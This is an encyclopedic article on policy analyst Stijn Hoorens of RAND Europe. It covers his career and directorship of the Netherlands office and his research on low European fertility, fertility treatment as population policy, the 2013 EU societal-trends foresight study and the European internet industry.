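# Stijn Hoorens: career and research at RAND Europe

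## Education, posts and present role at RAND Europe

Stijn Hoorens is a policy analyst who directs RAND Europe's Netherlands office in The Hague. RAND Europe is a not-for-profit organisation that researches public policy for governments and other clients. Hoorens has published with RAND Europe since at least 2004 and headed its Brussels office before taking on the Dutch one. Encompass' undated author biography, *Stijn Hoorens*, lists research on illicit markets, security, demographic issues, emerging technologies, employment and skills.

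Security Delta, a Dutch network of security organisations, called Hoorens "director of RAND Europe Netherlands" in the news item *New HSD Partner RAND Europe Opens Office in The Netherlands* (2024) and "Office Director" in *Introducing New HSD Premium Partner* (2025). In July 2026, RAND's Netherlands page listed Hoorens as "Office Director, RAND Europe Netherlands", along with the research grade "Senior Research Leader", and gave Hoorens's e-mail address as the contact for the office. Hoorens therefore very likely still held the post in mid-2026. The directorship covers only the Dutch office. RAND Europe as a whole has a president, Hans Pung, whose appointment to succeed Jonathan Grant RAND (2012) announced in October of that year.

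Hoorens's education is unconfirmed because neither the Encompass biography nor the RAND and Security Delta items that name his posts list a degree, university or year.

### RAND Europe and how it works

RAND began after the Second World War as a research division of the US Air Force. Security Delta says RAND now has around 2,000 staff worldwide, about 200 of them in Europe. RAND lists three legal bodies that make up RAND Europe: a community interest company in Cambridge (a British type of company that has to serve a public benefit), an international non-profit association in Brussels and a foundation in The Hague. Pung is president of the first and secretary-general of the other two. So although Hoorens directs the office in The Hague, Pung holds the top position in the Dutch foundation.

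According to RAND, RAND Europe started in 1992 in a suite of rooms at Delft University of Technology, under the name European-American Center for Policy Analysis. It took its present name five years later, and grew by buying a transport economics consultancy in The Hague that had a small office in Cambridge. The Cambridge office expanded, and in 2006 RAND Europe consolidated its operations there. It opened an office in Brussels in 2008 to serve clients in the European institutions. After Britain voted to leave the EU in 2016, RAND Europe turned the Brussels office into a non-profit association so that it could keep working for clients in the EU.

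According to RAND's topic page *Netherlands*, RAND Europe had its headquarters in the country from the mid-1990s to 2006 and reopened an office there in 2024. This matches the 18-year absence that Security Delta reported at the opening. The withdrawal may not have been quite complete in 2006, because a staff list from January 2008, copied on Powerbase's wiki page *Rand Europe*, still has one senior researcher attached to "Cambridge and Leiden offices".

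Policy analysis, which was part of the organisation's original name, is the systematic comparison of a government's options for dealing with a problem, using data, models and expert judgement to inform a decision. If a ministry wants to reduce road congestion, for example, the analysts first agree with it what would count as success, such as shorter journeys at an acceptable cost and without extra pollution. They draw up the options, including doing nothing, and estimate how each would perform against those criteria. Then they check whether the ranking of the options would hold under different conditions, such as a recession or much cheaper fuel. The resulting comparison shows the ministry the trade-offs, but the ministry still has to choose, because the choice depends on a judgement about how much pollution an hour of saved travel time is worth.

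The methods vary with the question. RAND describes large-scale data analysis and scenario planning as its established methods, and gaming and foresight as newer additions. In gaming, participants play out decisions under set conditions. Foresight is the structured study of possible futures, meant to prepare decisions and not to predict one outcome. Researchers also evaluate whether policies already in force have done what they were supposed to do.

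RAND Europe does much of this as commissioned research, in which a client pays for a study and sets its question. On its member page at Security Delta, RAND Europe says its clients include governments, foundations, charities, universities and companies.

In 2016 Hoorens managed a study of online drug sales for the WODC, the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Security and Justice. According to RAND's *Taking Stock of the Online Drugs Trade*, the Dutch government had become concerned about hidden online marketplaces for illegal drugs and the country's part in the trade. The WODC asked RAND Europe to describe the scope and size of the trade and to set out how law enforcement might detect it and intervene. The team analysed data scraped from the largest marketplaces, interviewed experts and investigators, and reviewed the literature and case files. Two outside academics took part, Judith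 Aldridge of the University of Manchester and David Décary-Hétu of the University of Montreal. The study set out four broad strategies for law enforcement: intercepting parcels in the post, monitoring the marketplaces, taking them down, and using conventional police methods such as surveillance.

When a client both pays for research and sets the question, readers may doubt its independence. RAND requires peer review for all its monographs, the series in which it publishes major findings, and prints a notice that its publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors. *Low fertility in Europe* (Hoorens, Clift and colleagues, 2011) carries this notice. Reviewers can catch a weak estimate or a conclusion that goes beyond the data, but they can do much less about a question that the client framed too narrowly, since the framing comes before the research. Because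 clients set the questions, a list of Hoorens's subjects partly reflects what European governments wanted to know at the time and is weak evidence of a personal research programme.

### From co-author to head of the Brussels office

By 2004 Hoorens was publishing with RAND Europe. *Low Fertility and Population Ageing*, published that year, examines the causes and consequences of low birth rates and the policy options for dealing with them. Hoorens is the second of its eight authors, after Jonathan Grant, who was president of RAND Europe by the beginning of 2008.

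Hoorens was not first author until a year later, on a smaller publication, *Richting een beleidsevaluatie cultuur in Nederland* ("Towards a policy evaluation culture in the Netherlands"). Hoorens and Oortwijn (2005) argued that if the Netherlands wanted to base public policy on evidence, it would have to build evaluation into the policy cycle of preparing, carrying out and revising policies. They thought this depended on culture as much as procedure and would require coordination between ministries, transparency and credibility. They also recommended that the Dutch study where other countries had succeeded or failed. The subject is closely related to RAND Europe's own business, since a government that evaluates more of its policies is also likely to commission more evaluations.

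The working paper is in Dutch and concerns a Dutch question, and RAND Europe still had its headquarters in the Netherlands when the paper came out. It is therefore plausible that Hoorens started in the Dutch office, though author lists alone cannot confirm this. They also do not show the year Hoorens joined, but it was 2004 at the latest if Hoorens wrote the monograph as a member of staff.

Lead author and project manager are roles on a single study. The first firm date for a post held by Hoorens is 17 January 2008, when the staff list that Powerbase copied gave Hoorens's title as "Senior Analyst". This appears to have been a middle grade, since the other titles on the list range from associate analyst and analyst to research leader and director. Pung was on the same list as director of defence and security.

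In June 2011 RAND Europe published an update of the 2004 fertility study. RAND's press release for it, *Low Fertility in Europe* (2011), quotes Hoorens as its "Lead author". Hoorens was now listed first of seven authors and Grant last, the reverse of their order in 2004. The Online Books Page's *More about Stijn Hoorens*, a library catalogue entry, lists two more co-written RAND books, one on labour force participation and income inequality in Europe (2011) and one on the European internet industry (2012). Hoorens was by then working on several unrelated subjects at once, which is common in an organisation that relies on commissioned work.

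The Brussels post is harder to date. Its first holder was Constantijn van Oranje-Nassau, a Dutch prince who had been in charge of information policy and economics at RAND Europe. Daily Research News Online's *RAND Sets Up Brussels Base* (2008) reported that the office opened on 1 May 2008 with van Oranje-Nassau at its head. Grant, as president, told the publication that the office would let RAND Europe diversify and enlarge its client base and so play a larger part in informing European policy. Van Oranje-Nassau's background suited these aims, as he had worked at the European Commission in the cabinet (the private office) of the Commissioner for Foreign Affairs.

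Van Oranje-Nassau returned to the Commission in 2010, first as an adviser and later as head of cabinet to Neelie Kroes, the Commissioner for the Digital Agenda, according to Prince Claus Fund's *HRH Constantijn*. His post as head of RAND Europe's Brussels office had presumably fallen vacant by then. RAND's *Hoorens, Pardal present at drug policy conferences* (30 November 2022) is the earliest dated source that places Hoorens in the post, and it describes him as "a senior research leader and director of RAND Europe's Brussels office". An undated biography at Encompass calls him "associate director at RAND Europe" and "head of RAND Europe's Brussels Office". Hoorens may have succeeded van Oranje-Nassau directly, or somebody else may have run the office in between. It is also unclear whether he was "associate director" before he became "senior research leader" or whether the two roles overlapped.

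The 2022 news item reported on the Franz Trautmann Lecture, which Hoorens gave at the invitation of the International Society for the Study of Drug Policy. Hoorens spoke about the difficulties of running and evaluating an experiment with regulated cannabis at the society's conference in Lisbon, which had 148 participants from 22 countries. RAND Europe was to host the next annual conference, in Belgium in May 2023. In the news item, Beau Kilmer, co-director of RAND's Drug Policy Research Center, said that "Stijn and others at RAND Europe" had been at the cutting edge of drug policy analysis for nearly 20 years. Because Kilmer is a colleague and RAND published the item, the outside society's invitation is better evidence of Hoorens's standing in the field.

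### Directing the Netherlands office

Sometime between that November and the autumn of 2024, Hoorens moved from the Brussels post to the Dutch one. RAND Europe celebrated the opening of the new office on 3 October 2024 in the Mauritshuis, a museum in The Hague, during the city's Cybersecurity Week. That evening it also presented a report on the resilience of Dutch society that Hoorens co-wrote. Security Delta names four people on the panel. One was Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, whose presence was useful to a new office that had to earn its income from public bodies. The others were Marco Zannoni, a director at the NCTV, the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security; Ruth Harris, who led RAND Europe's defence and security research; and Maksym Skrypchenko of the Transatlantic Dialogue Center, a Ukrainian think tank. The Center's own account, TDC (2024), also lists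 Paul van Hooft of RAND Europe.

Hoorens explained the return by saying "The Netherlands is the gateway to Europe", and also spoke of a stronger presence and closer work with partners. A year later Security Delta reported a team of 15. In the same report, Hoorens said RAND Europe would gain from the network's contacts in the Dutch security sector and would bring it international data, research methods and connections abroad. Hoorens also cited Dutch interest in using evidence to make decisions and the country's well-educated researchers with foreign languages, which mattered to RAND Europe as an employer. Hoorens wanted RAND Europe to become the policy research institute with the most influence on decisions across Europe.

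Judging by these remarks, a national office director has to find clients and partners, recruit staff, and explain to Dutch officials what an organisation based mainly in Cambridge can offer them. The same Security Delta item lists work on organised crime, cyber threats, extremism, defence industrial policy, military preparedness and knowledge security (the protection of sensitive research from foreign powers), as well as education, employment and health care. It also names TNO, the large Dutch organisation for applied research, as a partner.

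It is less clear how far the director also steers the research. RAND Europe's *Senior Research Analyst / Research Leader*, a 2026 vacancy for a defence researcher with fluent Dutch, describes a job leading projects in the Netherlands, helping with bids and proposals, and keeping up contacts with funders. For strategic objectives, however, it refers the candidate to the leadership of a research group, which is organised by subject. Although this is not the director's own job description, it suggests that staff in The Hague answer at least in part to group leaders outside the national office. The staff list on RAND's Netherlands page also suggests this, since it includes the deputy chief executive of RAND Europe and a co-director of its China initiative, who both have duties well beyond the Dutch office. Hoorens is a researcher as well as director, with the second title of senior research leader,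 and was still writing while the office was being set up, as the 2024 report shows.

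## Research on low birth rates and population ageing

Hoorens's earliest known work at RAND Europe was on low birth rates, and Hoorens returned to the subject repeatedly until 2011. All of these studies rely on the total fertility rate. The rate for a given year is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if, at each age, she had children at the same rate as women of that age did that year.

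Demographers calculate the total fertility rate by multiplying the yearly births per woman in each age group by the number of years the group spans, then adding up the results. In the 2002 British data in RAND's study of fertility treatment, women aged 25 to 29 averaged 0.091 births a year and women aged 35 to 39 averaged 0.043. The rates for the seven five-year groups between 15 and 49 add up to 0.328, and multiplying that by five gives 1.64 children per woman.

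Without migration, a population needs a fertility rate of about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. The rate is slightly above two because some girls die before they can have children and slightly more boys than girls are born. At a rate of 1.5, each generation is about 71 per cent as large as the one before (1.5 divided by 2.1), so after two generations about half is left. In its 2011 monograph on fertility, RAND puts the halving time at under 70 years.

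The total fertility rate measures period fertility, meaning the births of a single year. Completed fertility is the number of children that women born in a particular year have had by the end of their childbearing years. It is the better guide to family size, but nobody can know it for women born in 1990, for example, until well into the 2030s.

The two measures diverge when women start having children later. Suppose the mean age at birth rises by 0.1 year every year. Over ten years it rises by one year, so those ten years contain only nine years' worth of births, and the period rate is a tenth too low. An observed rate of 1.5 would then correspond to 1.5/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.67. Demographers call this distortion a tempo effect. The simple correction assumes that all women delay by the same amount and still have the children they put off. Once the mean age stops rising, the period rate goes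 up again even though nobody is having a larger family.

### The 2004 study of policy and births

The European Commission's department for employment and social affairs paid for *Low Fertility and Population Ageing*. RAND set out to examine how far economic and social conditions influence people's decisions about marriage, children, migration and work, how those decisions affect the size and age structure of the population, and which policies could change that structure or soften its effects. The eight authors reviewed the literature, analysed data on the 15 member states and 10 applicant countries, and studied France, Germany, Poland, Spain and Sweden in depth.

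In *Population Implosion?*, a 2005 summary of the monograph, Grant, Hoorens and colleagues concluded that governments can slow a fall in fertility under the right circumstances, but that no single policy is sure to work and one that succeeds in one country may fail in another. They mainly contrasted Spain with France. In 1971 Spain had one of the highest fertility rates in Europe, and the Franco regime banned contraception and encouraged large families. A generation later, Spain was a democracy with no explicit population policy and had the second-lowest rate of the 15 older EU member states. France had promoted births for decades, with subsidised childcare and rewards for families with three or more children. Its rate rose between 1993 and 2002 and was the second highest in Europe.

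This is weak evidence that policy made the difference, because Spain's society and economy changed along with the regime. No EU government is likely to ban contraception to raise the birth rate, so Sweden is the more useful case. In the 1980s it reversed an earlier decline in fertility with flexible working hours, good childcare and long, well-paid parental leave, though the government had not introduced any of these to raise births. But leave payments depended on earnings, and when the economy weakened in the 1990s, fertility fell again, to a record low in 1999.

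The birth rate in eastern Germany collapsed within three years of reunification, while the rate in western Germany stayed fairly stable. Grant and colleagues attributed the collapse more to social upheaval than to policy changes, since women worried about their economic situation were less likely to have a child in the next year or two. Poland's birth rate also dropped sharply after 1989, during its transition to a market economy.

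The team rejected immigration as a way to reverse population ageing, because the numbers needed would be politically unacceptable and the immigrants would themselves grow old. Raising births takes a generation to add workers to the labour market, while politicians face an election every four or five years. The team thought this explained why governments preferred measures with quicker results, such as longer working lives and more women in employment.

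### Fertility treatment as population policy

Two years later Grant and Hoorens took up a narrower question, whether wider access to fertility treatment could raise the birth rate. With Federico Gallo and Jonathan Cave, they gave a preliminary answer in *Should ART Be Part of a Population Policy Mix?* (2006), for a congress of fertility specialists in Prague. Assisted reproductive technology (ART) is mainly in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body. Hoorens was second author of this paper and first author of the follow-up about Denmark and the UK, which *Human Reproduction* published in 2007 (cited in Habbema, Eijkemans and colleagues, *The effect of in vitro fertilization on birth rates in western countries*).

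Ferring Pharmaceuticals, which sells fertility drugs and so had an interest in a favourable finding, funded the 2006 study with a research grant. The authors thanked three Ferring employees for contributions and comments. RAND disclosed the grant and printed the model's equations and data in an appendix, so other researchers could check the result.

The model divides the women in each age group into fertile women, subfertile women, whom treatment can help, and sterile women, whom it cannot. Each age group's birth rate is f × F + s × S, where f and s are the shares of fertile and subfertile women and F and S are their birth rates. Multiplying the number of treatment cycles by the success rate per cycle gives the births to subfertile women. The authors estimated f, s and F from data and then varied S to see how more or less treatment would change the total fertility rate.

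They chose Denmark and the UK because the two countries were demographically similar but differed in their use of treatment. Denmark reimbursed three cycles in public clinics, and treatment accounted for 4.2 per cent of its births in 2002. In the UK, where reimbursement varied by region, the share was 1.4 per cent.

| Scenario (2002 data) | UK, children per woman | Denmark, children per woman |
|---|---|---|
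| No fertility treatment | 1.62 | 1.65 |
| Observed rate | 1.64 | 1.72 |
| UK with Danish use of treatment | 1.68 | – |
| All subfertile women reach the birth rate of fertile women | 1.84 | 1.89 |

Danish levels of use would therefore add 0.04 to the British rate. The authors estimated that this would cost £250 million to £430 million a year, or £15,000 to £25,000 per additional birth. They compared this with an older estimate that a 25 per cent increase in child benefits raises the rate by 0.07, which they costed at £50,000 to £100,000 per additional birth. They concluded that treatment could form part of a population policy, but acknowledged that child benefits also help children who would have been born anyway. The effect on ageing was slight, with the ratio of people over 65 to people of working age 1.7 per cent lower in 2050 than it would otherwise be.

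The authors themselves raised a serious objection, that couples who count on treatment may wait longer before trying for a child, while treatment also becomes less effective with age. In an exploratory model fitted to Danish data, couples who knew about treatment but had to pay for it delayed having children, and the total fertility rate dropped from 1.72 to 1.33. When treatment was free, it rose to 1.87. These figures rest on invented parameters and are not forecasts, but they show that treatment could raise or lower the fertility rate depending on how couples respond.

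Te Velde, Eijkemans and colleagues (2008) objected more strongly in a letter from the Netherlands, *Can assisted reproductive technologies help to offset population ageing?* BioEdge's *Will IVF raise fertility in ageing societies?* (2008) quotes them as criticising "inappropriate definitions and flawed assumptions". They argued that most couples who have not conceived after a year do not need IVF, and that a policy that produced more twins and triplets would harm the health of mothers and children. In a reply with the same title, Hoorens, Gallo and colleagues (2008) denied most of the allegations.

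The four critics and two other researchers then tested the point by simulating 100,000 women who all wanted two children. In the simulation, 76 per cent of the women conceived naturally within a year of trying, and about half of the rest did so in the following year. Habbema and colleagues found that offering IVF after one year raised the total fertility rate by 0.11 compared with no IVF, around half the maximum effect in the RAND model. When they reran the simulation assuming, as the RAND model did, that no couple conceives naturally after the first year, the increase was 0.25, close to RAND's figure. This is strong evidence that the assumption accounts for the gap and that the RAND maximum was too high.

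The smaller estimate of 0.04 has the same weakness, because the model counts every treatment birth as additional. In the Dutch simulation, IVF after one year produced 28,730 children but raised the total number of children by only 11,680. IVF after three years produced 11,230 children and raised the total by 7,680. A rough calculation applying these proportions to the British case cuts the 0.04 to between 0.016 and 0.027 and raises the cost per additional birth to between about £22,000 and £61,000. Treatment could still be cheaper than child benefits, but the advantage is much less certain, and the calculation leaves out medical care for premature twins and triplets.

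British use of fertility treatment has since moved towards the Danish level of 2002. *Shifting the reproductive window*, an analysis of all UK treatments from 1991 to 2018, found that treatment contributed 3.0 per cent of the total fertility rate in 2018, about 0.05 children per woman. For Czechia, Kocourková, Šťastná and Burcin (2023) calculated in *The influence of the increasing use of assisted reproduction technologies* that the 2020 rate of 1.71 would have been 1.65 without treatment. The 2006 study was therefore about right on how much treatment contributes, assuming that none of the births from treatment would have happened without it.

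Chanfreau and Goisis warn that presenting fertility treatment as a solution to falling fertility tends to favour socially advantaged groups, and that treatment cannot fully make up for very late childbearing. Mburu, Kiarie and Allotey (2025), in *Infertility services in the context of decreasing total fertility rates*, point out that a falling fertility rate does not necessarily mean more infertility, since people may simply have fewer children or none. The case for treating couples who want a child and cannot conceive does not depend on the national birth rate. Hoorens later worked on the broader question of financing as second author of the review *The Costs and Consequences of Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Connolly, Hoorens and Chambers, 2010).

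### The 2011 update

Hoorens led the update of the 2004 study while births were rising. RAND Europe's own board of trustees funded the work, according to the preface. The seven authors asked whether fertility was really recovering, why, how regions and groups differed, and whether the 2004 conclusions needed adjusting. They kept four of the earlier country cases and replaced France with the UK.

Between 2000 and 2008 the total fertility rate rose in 23 of the 27 EU countries, and in ten of them by more than 0.2, but it was still below 2.1 in every country and below 1.5 in 14. The team described a "two-speed" Europe, with higher rates in the north and west than in the south, centre and east. Sweden's rate was about 1.9 and Spain's was 1.5. Germany's had stayed below 1.4 since 1990 despite generous family support. The team linked this partly to inflexible childcare and the expectation that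 men would earn the family's income.

The recovery was largely a matter of timing. Women in their thirties had been having more children since the 1970s and 1980s, but falling fertility among younger women had cancelled this out. When the younger women's rates stopped falling, the total rose. Couples were having about as many children as couples had 30 years earlier, but later in life. Hoorens, Clift and colleagues (2011) attribute the recovery to "older childbearing" in the subtitle of their summary, *Europe's demography*.

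The team also looked for economic and social causes. Economic theory suggests that fertility falls as countries grow richer, because a parent who stops working gives up more income. But in several highly developed countries where many women worked, growth had become associated with higher fertility. The team thought that growth, women's employment and greater equality between the sexes had all contributed, but wrote that convincing evidence of cause and effect was nearly impossible to find.

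Migration played a modest part. Foreign-born women accounted for more than a fifth of births in many EU countries, but their fertility tended to converge with that of native women. In Sweden, this typically happened within two years of arrival.

The update's conclusions on policy were much the same as those of 2004. Measures that made it easier to combine a career with children seemed to do more than cash payments, and each measure on its own did little. Most EU countries had seen a recovery in birth rates despite widely differing policies, so policy was unlikely to be the main cause. In RAND's press release, Hoorens called the impact of any single family or fertility policy "relatively small". He also said that the economic crisis had added uncertainty and that early figures pointed to a fall in births. The rate had fallen in 13 EU countries in 2009, after falling in none in 2008.

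The press release opened by claiming that the post-war decline in birth rates had been reversed across Europe. This was a bolder claim than the monograph's, which reported only signs of recovery. RAND's list of the monograph's main points included a warning to policymakers against reading too much into the period figures.

Ageing, also a theme of the 2013 report on EU trends, would continue in any case because the large generations born after the war were approaching retirement, people were living longer, and the smaller generations born since the 1970s were now having children. The team judged that only several decades of fertility above replacement could reverse the trend. It expected the ratio of people over 65 to people of working age to double within four decades.

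### European births since 2011

In many countries the recovery did not last. The UK had one of the most dramatic increases in the 2011 study. The provisional fertility rate for England and Wales was 1.80 in 2005, but *Baby bust and baby boom* (Corfe and Bhattacharya, 2021) gives a rate of 1.58 for 2020.

Hoorens and his co-authors had expected the recession to interrupt the recovery in birth rates, so a fall just after 2008 is consistent with their account. The length of the decline is harder to reconcile with it, because if economic growth now encouraged births in rich countries with many working mothers, birth rates should have risen again as economies recovered.

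Evidence from Denmark has also weakened the view that couples were having the same number of children, only later. The OECD reports that Danish fertility has fallen by a similar amount with or without adjustment for later births. Births to older women have offset only part of the decline among younger women. Over the past decade, fewer women have reached the end of their fertile years with two or more children, and more have had none. Delayed births cannot explain this change, because these women have completed their families. Denmark alone cannot show what is happening across Europe, but it is an awkward exception because the 2011 study drew on the Nordic countries for its evidence that women's employment and gender equality could support fertility.

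The two-speed division has become less clear as well. By 2020 Czechia, at 1.71, was well ahead of England and Wales.

The conclusion that individual policy measures do little against wider social and economic change has held up better. Average public spending on families in the EU rose from 1.6 per cent of GDP in 2001 to 1.9 per cent in 2023, according to research by the insurer Allianz Trade, with Denmark spending the most at 4.0 per cent. Fertility still fell in many countries. This fits the conclusion but does not prove that the spending had no effect, since births might have fallen further without it.

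The 2006 study described a "low fertility trap" and stated that no country had ever recovered after its fertility rate dropped below 1.5. But Germany, which the study listed as continuously below that level from 1992 to 2004, reached 1.54 in 2019. A country can evidently recover from a rate below 1.5, although a rise of that size is far too small to stop its population from ageing.

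## Foresight and technology policy for the EU institutions

After the fertility update, Hoorens led a much broader foresight study for the EU institutions on how society might change by 2030 and how the EU should respond. Foresight analysts work with several possible futures because forecasts of most social and economic changes become unreliable over 15 or 20 years. A forecast states what will probably happen, ideally as a number with a date, so that anyone can check it afterwards. A finance ministry needs one to set next year's budget, and foresight analysts also use forecasts where good ones exist, as they do for ageing.

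ESPAS's *Global Trends to 2030* (2015) sorts ideas about the future by how uncertain they are. Projections extend trends already under way, such as demographic change. Uncertainties are known developments with unclear outcomes, such as the response to climate change. Wild cards are improbable events that would be deeply disruptive. A later ESPAS report uses a similar scale but puts the decisions people make today at the most uncertain end.

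### The EU's joint foresight network

The EU institutions study long-term trends together through a network called the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS). It began as a pilot project in the 2010 EU budget and became a preparatory action, a trial programme with its own funding, in the 2012 budget. Its founding members were the European Commission, the European Parliament, the Council's General Secretariat and the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service. The budget text included a request for a report to the incoming presidents of the institutions on the challenges and options for 2014 to 2019.

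A task force from the four bodies first commissioned a general report from the EU Institute for Security Studies, which appeared in 2012. For 2013 it commissioned three more, from the Brussels think tank CEPS on the economy, from FRIDE and Chatham House on governance and power, and from RAND Europe on society. ESPAS has grown since then and now brings together nine EU institutions and bodies, according to Noonan, Drozd and colleagues in *Global Trends to 2040*.

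### The 2013 study of societal trends

RAND Europe published its report on society, *Europe's Societal Challenges* (Hoorens, Guerin and colleagues, 2013), in December 2013. The 159-page report set out the trends and the problems they posed for policymakers. Hoorens was the first of ten authors. Two of the others, Benoît Guérin and Daniel Schweppenstedde, explained the method a few months later in a RAND commentary, *Building a Resilient Europe to Face Future Societal Changes to 2030* (2014).

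The team first reviewed more than 1,000 sources and analysed data on each theme. It looked for the evidence behind 33 widely discussed trends because it thought that some foresight exercises and much of the popular press were speculating. It then consulted over 200 experts from universities, think tanks, government and business through a Delphi exercise, and held interviews. This second phase helped the team work out what the trends would mean for policy.

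RAND researchers developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect a group's judgement without the pressures of a meeting. Each expert answers the same questions in confidence. The organisers then send everyone a summary, usually with the reasons behind the outlying answers, and the experts can revise their own. The organisers may repeat this several times, until the answers settle.

One question Guérin and Schweppenstedde mention is how likely men's life expectancy in the EU was to reach 85 by 2030. Suppose that most of a panel thinks this fairly likely and a few demographers think it almost impossible. The demographers could point out that men's life expectancy was about 78 in 2013 and that, as ESPAS notes, life expectancy was rising by two years a decade, which would bring it to about 81 by 2030. In the next round many of the others would probably lower their estimates, without anyone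 having to contradict a senior colleague in public. The demographers would have been right, since the figure for 2024 was about 79.

Confidential answers reduce the influence of status and of confident speakers, but they cannot supply knowledge that the whole panel lacks. Experts who have read the same literature may make the same mistake, and their agreement makes the conclusion look more reliable than it is. The result also depends on whom the organisers invite. A panel drawn from universities, think tanks, government and business may understand pension systems well but know less about how people outside those professions will react to reforms.

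The team then rated each trend by how much evidence there was for it and how uncertain its future course was. The two ratings could differ. By 2013, for example, there was plenty of evidence that people were spending more of their lives online, but nobody knew whether their online and offline identities would merge, which was another of the team's questions. Policymakers could use the ratings to give priority to trends that were almost certain to have some effect in the short to medium term. But the ratings did not measure the size of that effect, so policymakers who relied on them alone could overlook an unlikely development with very serious consequences.

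The report covers five themes:

- income inequality and the global middle class
- a growing and ageing world population
- employment and the changing labour force
- migration
- the power that individuals may gain in connected societies

The team derived 11 policy challenges from these and sorted them into three groups. "Investing in citizens" meant equipping people to take opportunities while protecting the most vulnerable. Under "a new growth paradigm", the team wanted governments to look at wellbeing as well as productivity, and to help businesses compete inside the EU and abroad. "Reinventing government" meant adapting public administration and services to the twenty-first century.

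The warning about inequality attracted the most attention. In *Europe's Societal Challenges*, a notice about the study, Population Europe reports that the team expected rising inequality to be the EU's most prominent social challenge in the coming decades. The team also thought the EU was entering a long period of slow growth and could not count on higher productivity to improve people's lives. It therefore recommended investment in health, inclusion, education, skills and connectivity.

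Some of the coverage went further than the study. European Sources Online's *Next Commission's main concern will be inequality, analysts predict* (2013), a catalogue entry for a news story, describes policymakers turning to a paradigm centred on society and "not growth". In its summary, RAND calls for attention to wellbeing beyond productivity growth and, in the same sentence, for businesses that can compete globally. A government would struggle to help businesses compete globally if it had stopped caring about growth.

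### Resilience as advice to governments

For the most uncertain trends, Hoorens and colleagues advised the EU to increase its resilience and limit its vulnerability. Preparations for one particular shock may go to waste if a different one comes, whereas sound public finances or a well-trained workforce will help in many crises. At a conference in February 2014, José Manuel Barroso, then president of the European Commission, accepted that "unpredictability cannot be avoided" but thought that politicians could avoid bad choices caused by a lack of information. He called for foresight to give them well-informed options.

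Nearly everyone can agree to be resilient without doing anything in particular, as Guérin and Schweppenstedde acknowledged in their commentary. Advisers often tell governments to choose robust policies, which perform well under different circumstances, or resilient ones, which can adapt when circumstances change. For example, a pension age can rise automatically with life expectancy. But such general advice may not help governments, which, in the commentary's words, "need to know what path is indicated".

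Guérin and Schweppenstedde proposed starting with the challenges most likely to materialise. Ageing will put pressure on welfare systems whatever else happens, so governments can prepare for it now without first settling what the world will look like in 2030. They argued that such preparation would also help the EU cope with unforeseen disruptions, and that experience with these challenges would teach it to plan flexibly and monitor trends.

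This is more useful than simply calling for resilience, but it works only when preparing for one problem also helps with another. ESPAS listed an uncontrolled pandemic among its wild cards in 2015, so a government that ranked dangers by likelihood would have put it well down the list. The investment in health and connectivity that the 2013 study recommended for other reasons would still have been valuable in 2020, when Covid-19 filled hospitals and millions of people had to work from home. But it would not have provided stocks of masks or a joint system for buying vaccines, which require planning for a pandemic specifically, even if one seems unlikely.

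### The 2015 ESPAS report and what has happened since

ESPAS's 2015 report drew "extensively" on the RAND Europe study and the three others it had commissioned. The overlap is clearest in the first of the report's five global trends, a richer and older human race with a growing middle class and wider inequalities. Rising inequality and exclusion is also one of the five policy challenges ESPAS set out for the EU. ESPAS condensed the four studies, its conference discussions and other literature into one text, so it is often impossible to tell which study a passage came from.

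Svitlana Kobzar, who co-wrote the RAND Europe study, presented its trends at an ESPAS conference. *ESPAS Global Trends 2030* (Noonan and Göpffarth, 2015) records her point that greater wealth in developing countries would turn many people into active and critical citizens. The European Environment Agency included the study in a list of reports on global trends, alongside work by KPMG and the Oxford Martin School. EU officials evidently knew the study, but this does not show that it changed any law or budget.

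ESPAS thought that the world population could peak at around 8.3 billion towards 2030. By 2026 the population had reached about that size and was still growing, and the United Nations' 2024 projections put the peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. That is closer to the 11 to 12 billion that ESPAS treated as a wild card than to its main projection. The mistake is probably not RAND Europe's, since ESPAS credits its population chart to the CEPS study.

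The projection for Europe has been much more accurate. ESPAS expected people over 65 to make up close to 23 per cent of the EU's population in 2030, and according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, the share was about 22 per cent in 2025. This projection was far easier to make because everyone who will be over 65 in 2030 was already about 50 or older when ESPAS published its report.

Inequality is the most important case for judging the RAND Europe study, and here its record is mixed at best. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which on Eurostat's scale is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has all of it. The EU's coefficient fell slightly, from about 31 in the mid-2010s to between 29 and 30 in 2024. But this measure leaves out wealth, and an EU average can hide increases in individual countries. The team was also concerned with new vulnerable groups, whose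 difficulties may not show up in the distribution of income. Still, if the 2013 warning meant that incomes in the EU would become steadily more unequal, it has so far been wrong. The expectation of slow growth has held up better, as the EU economy grew by roughly 1 per cent in 2024 and about 1.5 per cent in 2025.

### The European internet industry

The year before the societal trends study, Hoorens was also first author of *Towards a competitive European Internet industry* (Hoorens, Elixmann and colleagues, 2012), for which the team used scenarios, another foresight technique. The European Commission's department for the information society commissioned the report in 2010, and the team published it in May 2012. Hoorens and Jonathan Cave, who had also worked on the fertility treatment model, represented RAND Europe. Their co-authors were Dieter Elixmann of WIK-Consult, Man Sze Li of IC Focus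 and Gabriella Cattaneo of the market research company IDC. The fifth partner was an Italian research institute, the Istituto Superiore Mario Boella.

The Commission wanted to know what the industry could contribute to the European economy, what was holding it back, and what the EU would gain from the Future Internet Public-Private Partnership. The programme was launched in May 2011 to develop a shared set of software tools and test them in areas such as electricity supply, logistics and food production. The Commission put in €300 million over five years, and industry, research organisations and the public sector promised the same amount.

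The team measured the industry through market research, including an analysis of the 103 leading companies. It used industrial economics to identify barriers to growth and a macroeconomic model to estimate the programme's effects. To deal with uncertainty, it wrote three scenarios. In "Realistic", Europe recovers moderately from the financial crisis but small firms struggle. In "Tipping Point", networks of small firms lead a strong recovery. In "Slow Motion", a long slump makes companies and governments cautious, and new technology spreads slowly.

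European companies were strong in the slow-growing parts of the industry. Telecommunications services, in which European firms led, brought in 58 per cent of the industry's revenue, but the team expected them to grow by only about 5 per cent a year until 2015. It expected software and IT services, where Europe had a limited presence, to grow by 12 to 13 per cent. Few of the businesses that made their money from advertising or data were European. The team concluded that, on current trends, Europe would depend increasingly on foreign suppliers.

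This was a sound judgement. As an example of the competition, the team cited Amazon's cloud computing services, which it expected to bring in $1 billion in 2012. Amazon reported more than $100 billion in revenue from these services for 2024.

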